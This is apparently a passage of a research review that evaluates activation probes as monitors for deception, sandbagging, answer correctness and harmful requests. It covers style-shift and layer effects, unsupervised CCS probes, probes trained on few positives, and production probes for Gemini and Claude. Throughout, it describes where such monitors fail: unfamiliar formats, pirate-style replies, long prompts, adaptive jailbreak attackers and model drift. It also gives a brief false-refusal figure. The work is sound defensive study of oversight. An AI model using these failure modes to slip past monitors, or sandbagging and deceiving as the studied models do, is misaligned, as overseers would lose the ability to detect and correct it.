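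To test whether role-play data could produce a better probe, Yoo and Skapars searched for a subset of the 100 directions. They learned the weights from role-play examples but used labeled target examples to choose the directions. With 8 to 15 directions, the AUROC rose to 0.929 on the insider trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. Using the directions that the original probe weighted most heavily did no better than using the full probe.

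The search is weaker evidence for a shared representation than it may seem. If the role-play weights were random, about half of the 100 directions would have the right sign for the target by chance, and a search that uses target labels could select them. Repeating the search with shuffled role-play labels would show how much of the improvement comes from this selection.

Yoo and Skapars' other experiment avoided this problem by using no target data. They gave a language model the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each direction and asked it to rate how well the contrast would generalize. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated directions reached 0.881 on the insider trading reports, up from 0.706, but only 0.662 on sandbagging. These results all come from one layer of one model and one training dataset, so it is unclear how often the method would work.

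### Pirates, poets and robots

Kumar also tested whether probes trained on instructed lies about facts still work when the model writes in a different style. Kumar told Gemma 3 models to answer in one of eight styles, such as pirate, poet or robot, and collected 200 honest and 200 deceptive replies in each style. On ordinary replies, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99. Averaged over the eight styles, the AUROC fell to 0.76 for the 4B model and to 0.49, no better than guessing, for the 27B model.

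In a second experiment, Kumar added replies in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The table gives the mean AUROC on those four unseen styles in both experiments:

| Training data | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies, first experiment | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Ordinary replies, second experiment | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary replies and four styles | 0.98 | 0.98 |

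Most of the 27B model's improvement came before the new styles were added to the training data, although Kumar concludes that the failures came entirely from narrow training data. The second experiment used activations from layer 34 instead of layer 27, and this alone apparently raised the AUROC from 0.49 to 0.92. Training on four styles added another 0.06. Kumar's explanation covers only the 27B model, but the 4B model's score also rose between experiments.

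The difference between the layers is arguably the more important result. Both layers gave nearly perfect scores on ordinary replies, so a team that tested only on those would have had no reason to choose the layer that also worked on pirate replies.

It is also unclear what the improved probe detects. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. The original probes scored these examples as highly as real lies, so they probably respond to the instruction. Training on more styles may produce a more robust detector of instructions to lie, which might miss lies told without such an instruction.

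### Narrow data or defective probes

Results on correctness probes support the view that narrow training data causes failures of transfer. Cho and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on three others. The average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. When they trained on three datasets and tested on a fourth, it rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models, with the largest gain for Mistral 7B, from 0.39 to 0.81. The gain was at most 0.05 for the three GPT-2 models. These models are smaller and have no instruction tuning, and it is unclear which of these differences explains the smaller gain.

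These averages leave out a dataset called HaluEval, which Cho and colleagues exclude because its format is so different. The single-dataset probes scored only 0.18 to 0.47 on it. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the activations could be used to separate correct from incorrect answers almost perfectly, but the new probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the old one (absolute cosine 0.08). This is a problem for monitoring because operators can't keep unfamiliar formats out of a monitor's inputs.

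Harder tests provide evidence that the probes themselves are defective. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports on five probes for harmful requests, which had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad comparison of harmful and harmless texts. On 70 matched pairs of harmful and harmless versions, their AUROCs fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. At the original thresholds, the probes blocked 48 to 69 of the 70 harmless versions. They rarely blocked prompts from XSTest, a standard set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so passing that test didn't predict success on the matched pairs.

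Choosing new thresholds using labeled matched pairs didn't solve this, and the error rate on held-out pairs was still between 23% and 33%. Either the probes mostly learned to detect the topic of a request rather than its purpose, or the activations they use don't separate purposes along any single direction. Training new probes on matched pairs would help distinguish these explanations. If a linear probe still failed with plenty of this data, the problem would be the probe or the activations, and more varied training data wouldn't fix it.

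For deception and correctness, the evidence favors narrow training data as the explanation for probe failures, because new linear probes on the same activations usually succeed. A monitor's operators can broaden the data with the styles and kinds of deception they know about, but they may have no examples of the cases that worry them most. Natarajan and colleagues' results suggest that even the best framing prompt depends on the kind of deception.

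### Probes without labels

An unsupervised probe might avoid some of these problems, because it doesn't learn from a particular set of labels. The best-known method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022. It completes each statement in two ways, such as "Cats are mammals. Yes" and "Cats are mammals. No". A linear probe gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimizes the average of

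(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. Without the second term, the probe could output 0.5 for every text. A probe that only detects the word "Yes" would also have a loss of zero, so before training the probe, researchers usually subtract the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" texts.

The loss contains no information about which side is true. Reversing the signs of w and b turns every p into 1 − p, and if p⁺ and p⁻ add up to 1, the loss stays the same. Two runs can therefore return equally good solutions that point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. A few labeled statements are enough to determine the sign. But any other property that differs consistently within the pairs could also satisfy the loss, and using labels only to choose the sign doesn't prevent this.

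In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) tested the method on 16 models with pairs of harmful and harmless statements. In one dataset, the statements in each pair differed by a negation. Another also included freely rephrased opposites. One of their measures, the contradiction index, is the probability that the probe accepts both statements or rejects both, assuming the two judgments are independent. If the probe gives the harmless statement a probability of 0.92 and the harmful one 0.14, the index is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86, or 0.20.

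In the larger models, the index differed by only 0.07 on average between the two datasets. Replacing "not" with the meaningless token "ttt" changed it by 0.32. Sadiekh and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the probes respond to meaning and are robust to rephrasing.

However, they included only layers where the probe was at least 62.5% accurate. That was about half the layers in the larger models and 19% in the smaller ones, so the result covers only cases where the method worked to some extent. They also trained a separate probe for each dataset, so similar averages don't show that a probe trained on one dataset would work on the other, or that the two directions match. They averaged ten training runs without reporting how much the runs differed, which would have been informative because the method has more than one best solution.

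Training probes on labels still helps. In Cho and colleagues' experiments on four models, CCS, which uses no labels, had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.85, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 for supervised probes on the same questions.

### A handful of positive examples

When misbehavior is rare, a team may have thousands of harmless examples and only a few harmful ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this imbalance for spam and honesty. With 1 to 10 positive examples, adding many negatives to the training set worked better on average than using equal numbers of both.

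Adding negatives reduces noise only up to a point, as adding random examples does for a concept activation vector, because the noise from the positives remains. If a team starts with five examples of each class and both classes vary equally, extra negatives can at most halve the variance of the difference in means.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also used a language model to generate additional positives. At best, this improved performance about as much as doubling the number of real positives, but generating too many made the probe worse. This is plausible, because variations on five examples don't provide the information that a sixth real example would. Larger models needed fewer positives for the same performance.

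A probe is also hard to test with few harmful examples. Thousands of harmless examples allow a precise estimate of the false-alarm rate. But if the probe detects 9 of 10 held-out harmful examples, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Probes from two training runs could therefore differ greatly in detection rate without the test revealing it.

### Probes in deployed systems

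Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account from a laboratory in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini.

Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. For probes that average over tokens, this is partly because 100 harmful tokens in a prompt of 10,000 contribute only 1% of the average. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that use the highest-scoring token or short window instead, and these worked better on long prompts. They found that broad generalization required both a suitable design and varied training data, which suggests that narrow data and a defective probe can both contribute to the same monitor's failure.

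They set each threshold on one collection of data and tested it on others, including long prompts and jailbreaks that the probes were not trained on. The error rates therefore include errors caused by moving a threshold to new data, which AUROC does not measure. The best probes performed about as well as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Referring the 8% of prompts with uncertain scores to Flash reduced errors further, although the error bars are wide. The probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

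Results varied a lot with the random starting weights, especially for nonlinear probes. Kramár and colleagues therefore trained many probes and kept one that did best on validation data. This works if some of the variation reflects real differences in quality, but the selected probe's validation score will overstate its quality. Suppose the scores of 100 probes vary as much from real differences in quality as from noise in the validation set. The best-scoring probe will appear better than average by about 3.5 times the standard deviation of real quality, but only half of that advantage will remain on new data from the same source. A team that reports only the selected probe also hides how much results vary between single training runs.

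Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with a separate language model that classifies exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The combination could resist jailbreaks better than the small separate classifier alone, with a hundredth of the compute. This may be partly because the errors of the probe and the classifier were more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers. Low agreement between the parts of a monitor can thus be useful if each part is accurate and the system combines their outputs well. Low agreement between the probe and the classifier is little evidence of whether a retrained copy of the probe would agree with the original.

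The earlier system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used only separate classifiers. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Real traffic is the right data for checking false alarms, but this figure applies only to the traffic and classifier of that time.

The main results in the laboratories' papers are for particular trained systems. They don't show how often two equally good training runs would produce different classifications of the same prompt, or whether a probe would still work after an update to the model it monitors.

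### After a model update

Updating a model can change its activations for every text, even if users send the same prompts. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulates this by adding drift to embeddings, the vectors representing whole texts that safety classifiers use. The classifiers failed at a drift of about 1% to 2%, and the researchers recommend retraining them for every new version of a model.

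How worrying this is depends on what the percentage measures. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 768 coordinates has a total length of about 0.55, more than half the length of a unit vector. Because the drift was artificial, the experiment shows how sensitive the classifiers are to drift but not how far a real update moves the embeddings. The researchers expect real updates to be worse because they change embeddings in more varied ways.

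A probe's weights are nearly useless on an entirely different model. Cho and colleagues applied a GPT-2 probe to GPT-2 Medium and got an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on GPT-2 Medium. A GPT-2 Medium probe applied to GPT-2 got 0.50, which is chance level. Two versions of one model should be more alike, and a linear map fitted to both versions' activations on the same texts might preserve much of the probe's ranking of examples, as it did between different models in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. The threshold would still need to be reset, because even a small error in the map could shift every score.
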